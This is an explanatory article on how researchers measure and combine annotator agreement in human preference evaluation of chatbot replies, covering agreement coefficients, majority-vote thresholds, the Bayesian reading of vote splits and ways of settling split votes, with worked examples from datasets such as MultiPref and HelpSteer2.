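# Annotator agreement in human preference evaluation of conversational language models

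## What does it mean for annotators to agree about a chatbot's replies?

In human preference evaluation, a person called an annotator reads a conversation and two candidate replies to its last message, then records which reply is better. Developers use these judgments to train and rank the conversational language models behind chatbots. Annotators often differ over the same two replies, so many projects collect several judgments of each pair. Annotator agreement is the extent to which those judgments match.

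*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt from a real dataset in which a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. The paper shows two replies. Reply A has 356 words and works through a numbered list of factors, including style. Reply B has 53 words and says the choice depends on the individual's taste. Suppose four people compare them. The first finds A much better because it is thorough, and the second finds A slightly better. The third prefers B, thinking that a small question deserves a short answer. The fourth finds neither reply better and votes for a tie. The conversation with its two replies is an *item*, the four people are *annotators*, and each has cast one *vote*: A, A, B, tie. Developers usually derive a single *preference label* for the item from such votes, by majority or by some other rule.

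Projects differ in the answers they let annotators give. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human feedback, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that has no midpoint. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, also left out the tie. Their annotators chose among three strengths of preference in each direction, with a seventh option for two replies too bad to compare. The aim was to keep annotators from staying neutral and to make them look for small differences. However, an annotator who sees no difference must still choose one reply, and that vote then looks like any other slight preference.

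Comparing replies is most useful when no answer is simply correct. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish. No test can settle which is better, but a reader can still prefer one. Lambert also points out that people find it easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. A vote for one reply means only that the annotator preferred it to the other reply shown, and both may be wrong.

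### What developers do with the votes

The first use of preference labels is to train a reward model, which learns from them to give any reply a score. In the common Bradley-Terry method, the difference between two replies' scores determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other. If d is reply A's score minus reply B's, the probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^−d). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Developers adjust the reward model so that this formula gives higher probabilities to the replies people chose. They then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The annotators never see most of those replies, so any mistake the reward model has learned from their labels can spread well beyond the replies they judged.

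The second use is comparing models, usually by win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people voted on models that AI agents had trained. In one short round, a model listed as NVIDIA Instruct was compared with one of the agent-trained models 65 times. It won 39, lost 18, and eight had no winner. Its win rate is 66% if those eight count as half a win each, and 68% if they are left out.

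Public rankings still depend on such votes. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote before the site reveals the names. Arena's *FAQ* says that the company turns the votes into ratings with the same Bradley-Terry model and makes money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other firms. Developers also send it unreleased models, which appear under codenames. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as of April 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the ranking, and the company shares conversation data from the tests of unreleased models with their makers. In the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered the main table based on these votes. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the ranking by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, cautions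 that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and do not measure ability in any absolute sense.

Human votes now play a smaller role in training. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. For other tasks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies two dominant forms of supervision, pairwise preferences and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking a reply. A language model can also supply the preferences in place of a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a biased or overconfident AI judge can distort the training objective, and says many systems keep some human supervision for this reason. Other teams collect no new votes. In one stage of training, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, takes its prompts from a well-known human preference dataset, ignores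 the dataset's labels, and uses an existing open reward model to score every reply. According to Lambert, it is unknown how the leading companies divide the work between people and AI judges.

Human votes matter even to a developer who uses an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better reply in a person's place. The standard defence of such a judge is the percentage of items on which it agrees with humans. Jha (2026) notes in *Whose Gold?* that this percentage depends partly on which humans supplied the reference labels.

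### Two datasets with several votes per item

Most preference data can't be used to measure how far people agree. An Arena visitor votes on replies to their own prompt, and normally nobody else votes on the same item. Jha had the same problem with PRISM, a research dataset in which each conversation has a single participant. To study agreement, researchers need several votes on the same item, and they need the individual votes as well as the final label. Few public datasets provide both. Much of the research relies on two that do, because Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual judgments for them.

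MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 10,461 items with replies from six models. Four annotators judged each item: two ordinary crowd workers recruited through the online labour platform Prolific, and two experts who had passed a screening. *ResponseRank* (2025) defines the experts as holders of a graduate degree in the relevant domain. Zhang and colleagues count 189 annotators, while *ResponseRank* reports 227. Either count works out to around 200 items per person. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the annotators rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately before or alongside an overall preference. Studies of agreement normally use the overall preference, which has five possible values, from A significantly better through a tie to B significantly better. Having two annotators of each kind allows comparisons between crowd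 workers, between experts, and between the two groups.

For HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, annotators instead scored one reply at a time, from 1 to 5, on helpfulness and four other attributes. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, report these scores as 0 to 4, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. About 1,000 people in the United States did the work through the data company Scale AI. Three annotators first judged each item, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. A larger number of annotators on an item therefore indicates disagreement among the first three, and the average was 3.41 annotators per item.

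Annotators in that procedure don't state which reply they prefer, so researchers have to derive the preference from their scores. Zhang and colleagues subtract one helpfulness score from the other. An annotator who gives A a 4 and B a 3 counts as slightly preferring A. A gap of two points or more counts as a significant preference, and equal scores count as a tie.

This conversion loses information, because two replies can both deserve a 3 without being equally good. NVIDIA's annotators also compared the same replies directly, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the two kinds of judgment. Yet when two replies had the same helpfulness score, the annotators showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Part of that figure is probably an artefact, because the direct comparison had no tie option, and three people choosing at random between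 two identical replies would all pick the same one a quarter of the time. Even so, two equal scores are weaker evidence of indifference than a tie that an annotator has chosen explicitly.

NVIDIA's first release of HelpSteer2 also shows more agreement than the full set of annotations did. The team kept only the three most similar judgments of each item and dropped about 10% of the items because their scores were still too far apart. Together with the vendor's own checks, this removed roughly half of all annotations. Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded judgments, so they count about 12,000 items, compared with 10,681 in the original release. NVIDIA's follow-up, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), also used three to five annotators per item and filtered out outlying votes.

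### From shared answers to a coefficient

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of annotators judging the same item who gave the same answer. Four annotators form six pairs. If all four choose A, agreement is 100%. If one chooses B instead, only three of the six pairs match, and agreement drops to 50%. If two choose A and two choose B, two pairs match, and agreement is 33%.

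The necklace item received the votes A, A, B and tie, so only one of the six pairs of votes matches, and strict agreement is 17%. This measure treats "A" against "tie" as just as serious a conflict as "A" against "B", which seems harsh. Giving half credit to each pair in which exactly one person called a tie raises agreement to 42%, and giving those pairs full credit raises it to 67%. Dropping the tie and comparing the other three votes gives 33%. Ties are common enough for this choice to matter across a whole dataset. *ResponseRank* reports that they make up about 26% of votes in MultiPref after overlong items are removed. Preference strength raises the same problem, because requiring an exact match on the five-point scale makes "slightly better" against "much better" a disagreement even when both annotators chose A.

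Raw percentages have another weakness. Two people who never read the replies would still give the same answer some of the time, and they would do so more often with two options than with five. Chance-corrected coefficients compare the observed agreement with the agreement that unrelated answers would produce. The best known, for two annotators, is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

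Suppose two people judge the same 100 pairs of replies, with no ties, and agree on 70. Each picks A 60% of the time. If their choices were independent, both would pick A on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the pairs and both would pick B on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375, which means the annotators achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement above chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means agreement below it.

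"Chance" agreement here is calculated from how often each person gives each answer, whether or not anyone guessed. Two careful readers who both choose A on most items for good reasons will have high chance agreement, so lopsided answers cause problems.

Other coefficients adapt the idea to different data. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators and computes chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers rather than from each annotator's own answers. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used when votes are missing or items have unequal numbers of votes, and the analyst can decide how serious each kind of disagreement is. Cohen's kappa can also be weighted by the size of the disagreement when scores are on an ordered scale. With quadratic weighting, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between scores, so scores of 1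 and 5 count sixteen times as heavily against agreement as scores of 1 and 2.

Wang, Dong and colleagues chose the quadratically weighted kappa for HelpSteer2 because they thought a gap of four points should be penalized far more than a gap of one. They preferred it to Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha because, with about 1,000 annotators, the same people seldom judged the same set of items. The second reason is less compelling than the first, since neither alternative requires a fixed group of annotators. Still, later work on these datasets has followed their choice. Weighted and unweighted kappas are not directly comparable, because two annotators who often differ by one step, but rarely by more, will have a much higher kappa with the weights than without them.

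With two possible answers, Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of A votes. This value shrinks as the answers become more lopsided, whereas the chance term in Cohen's kappa grows. In every row of the table, the two annotators agree on 70 pairs out of 100, and only how often they pick A changes.

| Each annotator picks A | Observed agreement | Chance agreement (Cohen) | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
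|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% of the time | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.375 | 0.42 |
| 80% of the time | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

In the last row, the two coefficients support opposite conclusions about the same number of matching votes. Both are calculated correctly, but they are based on different assumptions about how two people would vote if they were not responding to the replies.

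### When nearly all answers are the same

The validation of *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) shows how extreme the effect can become. *PairPref* tests whether an assistant can tell when a user's remembered preference should shape its answer. Each test case pairs two situations with the same request, one where the preference applies and one where the assistant should set it aside. Two annotators checked 200 of these cases, in part to confirm that the two situations made a properly controlled comparison.

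One annotator accepted all 200 cases and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, and kappa was exactly 0. The arithmetic is short. The first annotator accepts everything and the second accepts 99.5%, so chance agreement is 1 × 0.995 = 0.995. That equals the observed agreement, and the numerator of kappa vanishes. (Gwet's AC1 for the same answers would be about 0.995.)

A second question in the same exercise produced a negative kappa. The two annotators judged whether the request was natural and answerable in each of 400 situations. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and they rejected none of the same situations. They agreed on 97.75% of the situations, slightly below the 97.77% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.010. On the main question, whether the preference applied in each situation, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985. Kappa was much higher despite the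 similar percentage because the situations were designed so that about half called for a yes and half for a no. The annotators could agree that often only by telling the situations apart.

The 0 is not evidence that the annotators were guessing, but the 99.5% can mislead as well. It doesn't show whether these two people would notice a faulty case, because only one fault was reported, and only one of them saw it. Lu and colleagues also conclude that agreement on the dominant answer does not establish agreement on the exceptions. When answers are this lopsided, the counts are more informative than any coefficient.

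Choices between A and B are usually safer if the order of the replies is random, because each letter then wins about half the time. The problem can return if the analyst records which model won instead of which position won. For example, two annotators comparing a strong model with a weak one might each prefer the strong model's reply 90% of the time and agree on 84% of items. If the analyst records the winning position, chance agreement is about 0.50 and kappa is 0.68. If the analyst records the winning model for the same votes, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.11. A kappa for preference data is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of answers used to calculate it.

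### Agreement and correctness

All of these measures compare annotators with one another, so they assess reliability, which is how far the result would stay the same if someone else did the judging. Even a perfect score cannot establish validity, which is whether the label is right, because no agreement coefficient includes the right answer in its formula.

In the *PairPref* validation, two annotators judged which situation called for the preference in each of 200 cases, without seeing the original labels. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (kappa 0.985), but in 16 cases (8%) both gave the reverse of the original label. All 16 were among the 107 cases in which the researchers had rewritten a situation shortly before the check, so the rewriting may well have changed the correct answer. Kappa measures only the agreement between the two annotators, so the researchers could find this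 discrepancy only by comparing the annotators' answers with the original labels.

Annotators can also agree for a bad reason. *Crowd & Prejudice* (2012), a theoretical paper on crowd work, considers workers who share a prejudice, meaning a cue they all agree on but that carries no information about the true label. If a system has no verified answers and treats agreement as a sign of correctness, there is always an equilibrium in which everybody reports the prejudice, including the workers who know better, because a worker who expects the others to follow the cue does best to follow it too. The paper finds that a small number of items with known answers is generally enough to break this equilibrium. In chatbot evaluation, length is an obvious candidate for such a cue. If all four people in the necklace example had picked the 356-word reply because long answers look thorough, they would have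 agreed perfectly, but their agreement would not have been evidence of which reply served the user better.

High agreement may result from filtering. In the direct comparisons that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected, the weighted kappa of the raw votes was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar votes on each item and removed the items on which even those three were far apart. Removing the items with an average vote of zero raised it to 0.878. These steps may be sensible for training, where the team wanted clear signals, but they raised kappa by removing dissenting votes and contested items, without any annotator changing their mind. The final figure describes only the remaining votes, and users may ask questions like those in the removed items.

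Low agreement limits validity, at least where one correct answer exists. If two people agree no more often than they would by chance, at least one of them is not tracking the correct answer, and a single vote from either is a poor guide to it. High agreement, however, does not establish validity.

For many chatbot replies, it is also unclear which label is right. A claim about a date is true or false, so a vote on it can be correct or incorrect. For the necklace reply, "right" can only mean something like "what most users would prefer" or "what the instructions to annotators asked for", and these can differ. Four votes are a small sample of users' preferences, and the sample may be biased, depending on who was hired. Jha found MultiPref items on which both crowd workers preferred one reply and both experts preferred the other.

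## How do a few votes become a majority label?

A developer who wants one preference label per item needs a rule for combining the votes. Most rules set a majority threshold, the number or share of votes an answer needs to become the label. A *plurality* is more votes than any other answer received, however few that is. A *simple majority* is more than half the votes. A *supermajority* is a larger share, such as four of five votes, and *unanimity* is all of them.

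The necklace item received the votes A, A, B and tie. Reply A has a plurality, since no other answer has two votes, but it doesn't have a simple majority, because two is half of four. The item is therefore a win for A under the plurality rule and has no label under the other three.

Researchers use "majority" and "supermajority" loosely. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how research teams build text datasets, defines majority voting as picking the most frequent answer, which is a plurality rule, and applies "supermajority" to any rule that requires more than half. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), a study of manipulation in conversations with five annotators per dialogue, also uses "majority rule" for the most frequent label, and keeps all labels tied for first. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), the majority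 label is one that at least half of the annotators chose, so a 2–2 vote would produce two majority labels. Writing the threshold as "2 of 3" or "4 of 5" avoids the ambiguity.

### Majorities that appear by chance

When an odd number of annotators must each choose between two replies, one reply always gets more than half the votes. With three annotators, for example, at least two will make the same choice. The existence of a majority label is therefore not evidence that the annotators saw a difference between the replies.

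The size of the majority carries some information. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) asked three people to compare two records of an AI agent serving a customer, on a criterion such as friendliness, without allowing ties. All three agreed on 77 of the 150 pairs (51%) and split 2–1 on the other 73. All 150 pairs received a majority label, and the labels alone don't show which pairs were unanimous.

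If three annotators each chose between two responses by coin flip, they would be unanimous on 25% of items. Chang and colleagues found unanimity on 51%, about double that rate. Five annotators choosing by coin flip would split 3–2 on 63% of items, 4–1 on 31% and 5–0 on 6%, so even a 4–1 vote that looks decisive can easily arise by chance.

An odd number of votes guarantees a majority when there are only two possible answers, but not when annotators can also choose a tie. Suppose A, B and tie are equally likely. With three votes, each answer receives one vote in six of the 27 possible outcomes, so 22% of items would have no majority. With five votes, 90 of the 243 outcomes are 2–2–1 splits, so 37% would have none. A plurality rule doesn't help in these cases because the leading answers are level. It does help with four votes, where 44% of items would split 2–1–1 like the necklace item. Real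 annotators usually choose a tie less than a third of the time, which makes deadlocks rarer but doesn't rule them out.

### How often the label matches the pool

Even when annotators read the replies instead of guessing, their votes are a small sample of the preferences in the annotator pool. Let p be the share of the pool that prefers reply A to reply B, leaving ties aside. If a developer draws annotators from the pool at random and they vote independently, each vote goes to A with probability p.

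With three votes, A becomes the label if all three people choose it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do. The single vote for B can come first, second or third, so the second case has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is:

P(label is A) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a share p = 0.6 of the pool prefers A, the probability that most of three votes go to A is p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. The label therefore matches the pool's majority about 65% of the time, and on the other 35% of such items the developer records the less popular reply as the preferred one. With five votes, the probability of a match is p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)², or 68%.

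| Share of the pool preferring A | Label matches pool, 3 votes | Label matches pool, 5 votes | Votes split 2–1 | Votes split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | no majority to match | no majority to match | 75% | 63% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 72% | 58% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 63% | 44% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 48% | 26% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 27% | 8% |

Going from three votes to five helps little on the items where the label is least reliable. If 60% of people prefer one reply, the two extra votes make the majority about three percentage points more likely to choose it. At 70%, they add about five points. At 90%, three votes are nearly always enough.

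### What a split reveals about the pool

In practice a developer sees the votes but doesn't know p, and so has to infer p from the votes. Bayes' rule can do this, but it requires a prior, which is an assumption about how p varies across items, made before seeing any votes. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

After two votes for A and one for B, the plausibility of each value of p, the share of the pool that prefers A, changes in proportion to p²(1 − p), the probability of those votes given p. Scaling this curve so that its total area is 1 gives 12p²(1 − p). The area above p = 0.5 is 11/16, so there is a 69% chance that most of the pool prefers A. A 3–0 vote raises the chance to 94%. With five votes, the chance is 66% after a 3–2 split, 89% after 4–1 and 98% after 5–0.

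A 3–2 vote supports the majority slightly less than a 2–1 vote does, even though the winning side leads by one vote in both cases. Five votes that divide almost evenly are stronger evidence that the pool is almost evenly divided, and in such a pool a small lead is weaker evidence of which side the majority is on.

By the same calculation, the chance that one more annotator would side with the label is 60% after a 2–1 split and 80% after a 3–0 vote. The chance that a new panel of three would reach the same label is 63% after a 2–1 split and 86% after a 3–0 vote.

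These figures depend on the prior. If the pool is closely divided on most items, with p usually between about 35% and 65%, a 2–1 vote is weaker evidence. Under one such prior, a Beta(5, 5) distribution, the 69% falls to 61% and the 94% to 81%. The uniform prior predicts that half of all items will be unanimous with three votes, close to the 51% in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. This match suggests that the uniform prior wasn't far off for their pairs, although one percentage can't establish the prior's shape.

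Even five votes do not reliably separate clear items from contested ones. If the pool is split 50/50 on an item, five votes still come out 4–1 or 5–0 in 37.5% of cases, which can look like a clear preference. If 80% of the pool prefers the same reply, five votes split 3–2 in 26% of cases, and three votes split 2–1 almost half the time. The 3–2 items in a dataset are therefore a mixture of many that are contested in the pool and others that have a clear favourite but happened to get two dissenting votes.

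### Condorcet's jury theorem

The improvement from three votes to five is an instance of a result that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out for a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. The result assumes that every voter has the same probability of being correct, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are correct or incorrect independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority in an odd-sized group is more likely to be correct the larger the group is, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

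The theorem applies only when a right answer exists independently of the vote. When two chatbots give different dates for a battle, there is a right answer, and the majority vote of five annotators who each tend to know the date will be more reliable than one annotator's vote. The necklace item has a right answer only if the developer defines one, for example as the reply most of the pool prefers. The theorem then applies because, by definition, more than half the pool chooses the correct answer, but it implies only that enough votes will reveal the pool's majority preference.

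The assumption that votes are independent is hard to satisfy, even on factual questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they see the same evidence and share habits of thought. Every annotator of an item reads the same two replies, so a misleading cue such as length can affect most of them at once.

Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the items, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, which contains a misleading cue. A single annotator is then right on 62% of all items. Majority voting raises this to 67% with three votes and 70% with five, but it can never exceed 80%, however many people vote. On the misleading items, extra votes make the label more likely to be wrong, with the error rate rising from 70% with one vote to 78% with three and 84% with five. Sorting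 items by their shared cues makes the independence premise more plausible within each group, but in some groups most annotators are wrong, which violates the competence premise. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

### Agreement with a majority that includes one's own vote

Researchers often evaluate an annotator or an LLM judge by how often their choice matches the majority label. This inflates the result for an annotator whose own vote helped determine that label.

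If three annotators vote by flipping coins, they are unanimous 25% of the time, and all three match the majority label. The other 75% of the time, two of the three match it. Their average agreement with the majority is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%. With five annotators, chance agreement is 69%. An LLM judge that also guessed would match the same labels only 50% of the time, because its vote was not used to make them. A study that compared the humans' 75% with the judge's 50% would seem to show that people are much better at the task, even though both were guessing.

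Leave-one-out scoring removes this advantage by comparing each vote with the majority of the *other* votes. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied it to 1,752 comparisons of chatbot replies with four votes each. They set aside one vote and took the most common answer among the other three, choosing at random if answers were equally common. They repeated this for each of the four votes and averaged the results. Annotators matched the others 67.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for picking a reply at random. Each LLM judge was also scored against every set of three votes, so its score can be compared with the annotators' score. A judge built on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, reached 66.2%, almost the same as a human annotator.

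With only three annotators, the two remaining votes may disagree, so the study needs a rule for that case. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, compares each annotator with the other two only on scenarios where those two agree. This also prevents inflation, but it leaves out scenarios where the other two disagree, which are likely to be harder.

Measured agreement among the votes that Chang and colleagues collected depends heavily on the method. Of the 450 votes, 73 were lone dissents, so 84% matched the majority label. If each vote is compared with the other two on the same item only where those two agree, the figure is 76%. Using all the items, with a coin flip whenever the other two disagree, gives 68%, the same as the average pairwise agreement. Random voting would give 75% on the first measure and 50% on the other two, so the 84% is the closest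 of the three to what chance would produce.

Inflation can also make low agreement look higher than it is. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* examines how well majority labels represent individual annotators in eight tasks. For disgust labels, the majority label had a kappa below 0.3 with 27 of the 82 annotators. Each annotator's own votes counted toward the majority label, so those 27 people probably agreed with everyone else even less than the kappas suggest.

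An annotator whose vote did not count towards a majority label can still agree with it more than with the individual voters, because a majority vote averages out some of their slips and quirks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models labelled texts that three people had also labelled. Scoring the models against the humans' majority instead of against each person raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average. According to the paper, the majority labels are not necessarily more accurate, because the vote may also have overridden defensible minority readings.

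### What a stricter threshold gains and costs

A developer can require more than a simple majority. When 60% of the pool prefers one response on an item, a simple majority of five votes matches the pool's preference 68% of the time. If at least four of the five votes must agree, the resulting labels match it 79% of the time, but 58% of these items split 3–2 and get no label.

The share of votes required is a poor guide to how strict a threshold is. If annotators chose labels by coip flip, 37.5% of items would pass a 4-of-5 rule, 25% would pass a 3-of-3 rule, and 6% would pass a 5-of-5 rule.

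Requiring annotators to agree can remove most of the items in a dataset. Jha wanted to compare the crowd workers and experts of MultiPref without choosing a tie-breaking rule, a choice that can affect the outcome of model comparisons. Jha kept only the items on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other, which left 2,885 of 10,461, or 27.6%. This condition is looser than unanimity among all four, since each pair could agree on a different reply.

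The items that remain after filtering for agreement are also easier. *DelegationBench* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the majority label 73.4% of the time overall, but 83.5% on the 79 scenarios where the three annotators were unanimous. These figures imply a match rate of roughly 63% on the other scenarios, which make up about half of the total. If the benchmark had kept only unanimous scenarios, the same model would have scored about ten points higher.

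Evidence that unanimous labels are more reproducible comes from another task, hate speech detection. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers whether German TikTok comments expressed hostility to immigrants. The workers answered two yes-or-no questions: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. One comment stated that the far-right party AfD "is against criminal Ukrainians". All six workers who judged it said yes to the first question, and four of them said yes to the second, so the comment received the label "anti-immigrant".

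An expert then labelled 120 comments from the set without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. They agreed on 78 of the 81 comments where the crowd had been unanimous (96.3%), but on only 28 of the 39 where it had split (71.8%).

The split labels were clearly less reliable, but still better than chance. With only 39 comments, the 95% confidence interval around 71.8% runs from roughly 56% to 83%, above the 50% that coin-flipped labels would achieve. Hakimi and colleagues add that the expert agreed with individual crowd workers more than the workers agreed with one another (average kappas of 0.65 and 0.47), and they use this to justify using majority labels.

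The check is limited evidence about chatbot preferences. It used a single expert, whose answers are one more opinion, and almost any two groups would agree highly if the comments were easy. The crowd and the expert also both applied a written definition of hostility. Two people choosing between a thorough reply and a brief one often have no comparable definition, so an outsider might match their split labels less often.

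### Ways of settling a split

When the votes do not reach the threshold, the simplest solution is to discard the item. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), which labels the opinions that social media posts express, three people, including a senior reviewer, discuss or vote on disputed posts, and the team removes those whose ambiguity cannot be resolved. The stated benefit is that difficult cases do not artificially lower agreement, but, as with NVIDIA's filtered votes, the resulting figure covers only the remaining posts. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, calls such agreement "manufactured consensus" and argues that majority votes tend to erase the judgments of marginalized groups. For example, if a group making up a fifth of the pool consistently prefers B and everyone else prefers A, the label will be A 90% of the time with three votes and 94%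 with five.

Discarding items is easier to defend when the team examines them and reports why it dropped them. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, three people labelled each of 251 items and reviewers settled the unresolved cases. The team dropped eight items, four because the scenario was ambiguous and had no clear user request, and four because more than one label was defensible. Of the remaining 243, the three labellers had agreed on 165, split two to one on 67, and given three different answers on 11.

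In adjudication, someone with more authority or expertise decides the label. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, used it to compare emotional-support replies. Three annotators each chose one reply, the other, or a tie, and two matching votes made the label. If all three answers differed, an outside psychologist decided. Such a label reflects one person's judgment, because the annotators' votes cancel out, but it is recorded in the same column as labels that all three agreed on. Ren and colleagues calculated agreement (kappa) from the original votes, so adjudication did not raise it.

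Another solution is to collect more votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes bringing in a third or fifth annotator to break a tie. On a two-way question, asking a third person only when the first two disagree always gives the same label as asking three people every time, because a third vote cannot overturn two matching ones. Asking only when needed costs less, but it hides disagreement. If 70% of the pool prefers A, then in 36% of the cases where the first two annotators agree, a third would have disagreed with them. A 2–0 vote is therefore not equivalent to a 3–0 vote, and annotators will appear to agree more in a dataset built this way than in one with three votes on every question.

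A team can also record a split as a tie, or pick one of the leading answers at random, as Lyu and colleagues did when scoring agreement. Ren and colleagues showed their LLM judge each pair of replies in both orders and recorded a tie if it favoured a different reply each time. This is reasonable for a judge whose preference depends on the order of the replies. Recording a split as a tie is riskier with human votes, because two people who strongly prefer A and two who strongly prefer B produce the same label as four people who see no difference. A random choice makes a split look like a real preference, and another draw might reverse the label.

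More elaborate methods give some annotators more weight than others. The best known, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, estimates how often each annotator confuses one label with another across the dataset, then uses these estimates to infer each item's most probable true label. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* cites studies in which such methods improved on simple voting, but calls majority voting a strong baseline. These methods suit tasks where a correct label exists and some annotators are careless. In preference evaluation, a careful annotator with unusual taste can look unreliable, and the method would then give a sincere vote less weight. The survey recommends publishing the individual votes along with the final labels, which lets other researchers apply a different rule.

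## How much do annotators agree, and on which comparisons?

The early papers on training chatbots with human feedback reported agreement of roughly 60% to 80%. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, found that the annotators who produced its training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that a separate group did so about 77% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant reported about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowd workers. On MT-Bench, a 2023 test of 80 two-part questions, the same set of human votes showed 81% agreement when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included.

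Those models are now outdated, but the gap between the two MT-Bench figures still matters because it comes only from which votes the researchers counted. Recent studies differ in which votes they count and in several other ways, so an agreement figure means little without the number of annotators, the answers they could give and the statistic used to measure agreement.

### Five ratings of every turn

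*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes UPHELD, a dataset from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The team hired professional scriptwriters to write conversations between a user and an assistant about everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or fixing a printer. At each point in a conversation, the team withheld the writer's next line and had a language model write one instead. Annotators saw the conversation so far and both lines, without knowing where either came from. They rated how much information the two lines shared (from 1 to 5), how similar the style was (three levels) and whether the model's line was a reasonable way to continue (yes or no). Five people rated each of about 30,700 lines, which produced 153,578 labels.

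One conversation begins with a user who can't decide which car to buy. The writer suggests a popular truck and asks whether the user has test-driven one. The model responds with a numbered list of questions about seats, fuel, budget and so on. One annotator judged that the model's response shared no content with the writer's, differed in style and was an unreasonable continuation, but another person might have found the questions useful.

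UPHELD measures agreement on how closely a model's line resembles the human writer's, along with one yes-or-no judgment of quality. Annotators do not choose the better reply. A model's line can improve on the writer's and still score low for content, because annotators score content by whether the two lines convey the same information. UPHELD is therefore only indirect evidence about preference labels.

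The annotators' average Cohen's kappa was 0.33, and all five gave the same answer on about 25% of the data points. Five people answering at random would be unanimous on 6% of yes-or-no questions, about 1% of three-level questions and 0.2% of five-level questions. The 25% is well above all of these, but it would be much stronger evidence of agreement for the content score than for the yes-or-no question, and the paper gives only a single figure for unanimity. In its appendix, it reports at least some agreement on a leading answer for between about 70% and 90% of the data, depending on the question.

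Subasic and colleagues then sorted the data by how many of the five people chose the most common answer, and checked how often an LLM judge also gave that answer.

| People giving the most common answer | Yes-or-no judge matches it | 1-to-5 judge matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 (plurality) | 75.5% | 34% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 (majority) | 80% | 38% |
| 5 of 5 (full agreement) | 93% | 63% |

The two judges' columns are not comparable, because a judge with two possible answers will match by chance far more often than a judge with five. The rise within each column is more informative than the level. The 2-of-5 plurality in the first row can arise only on the content and style scales, because five votes on a two-option question always give one option at least three. The paper doesn't explain how it matched a judge's yes or no to scores on those scales.

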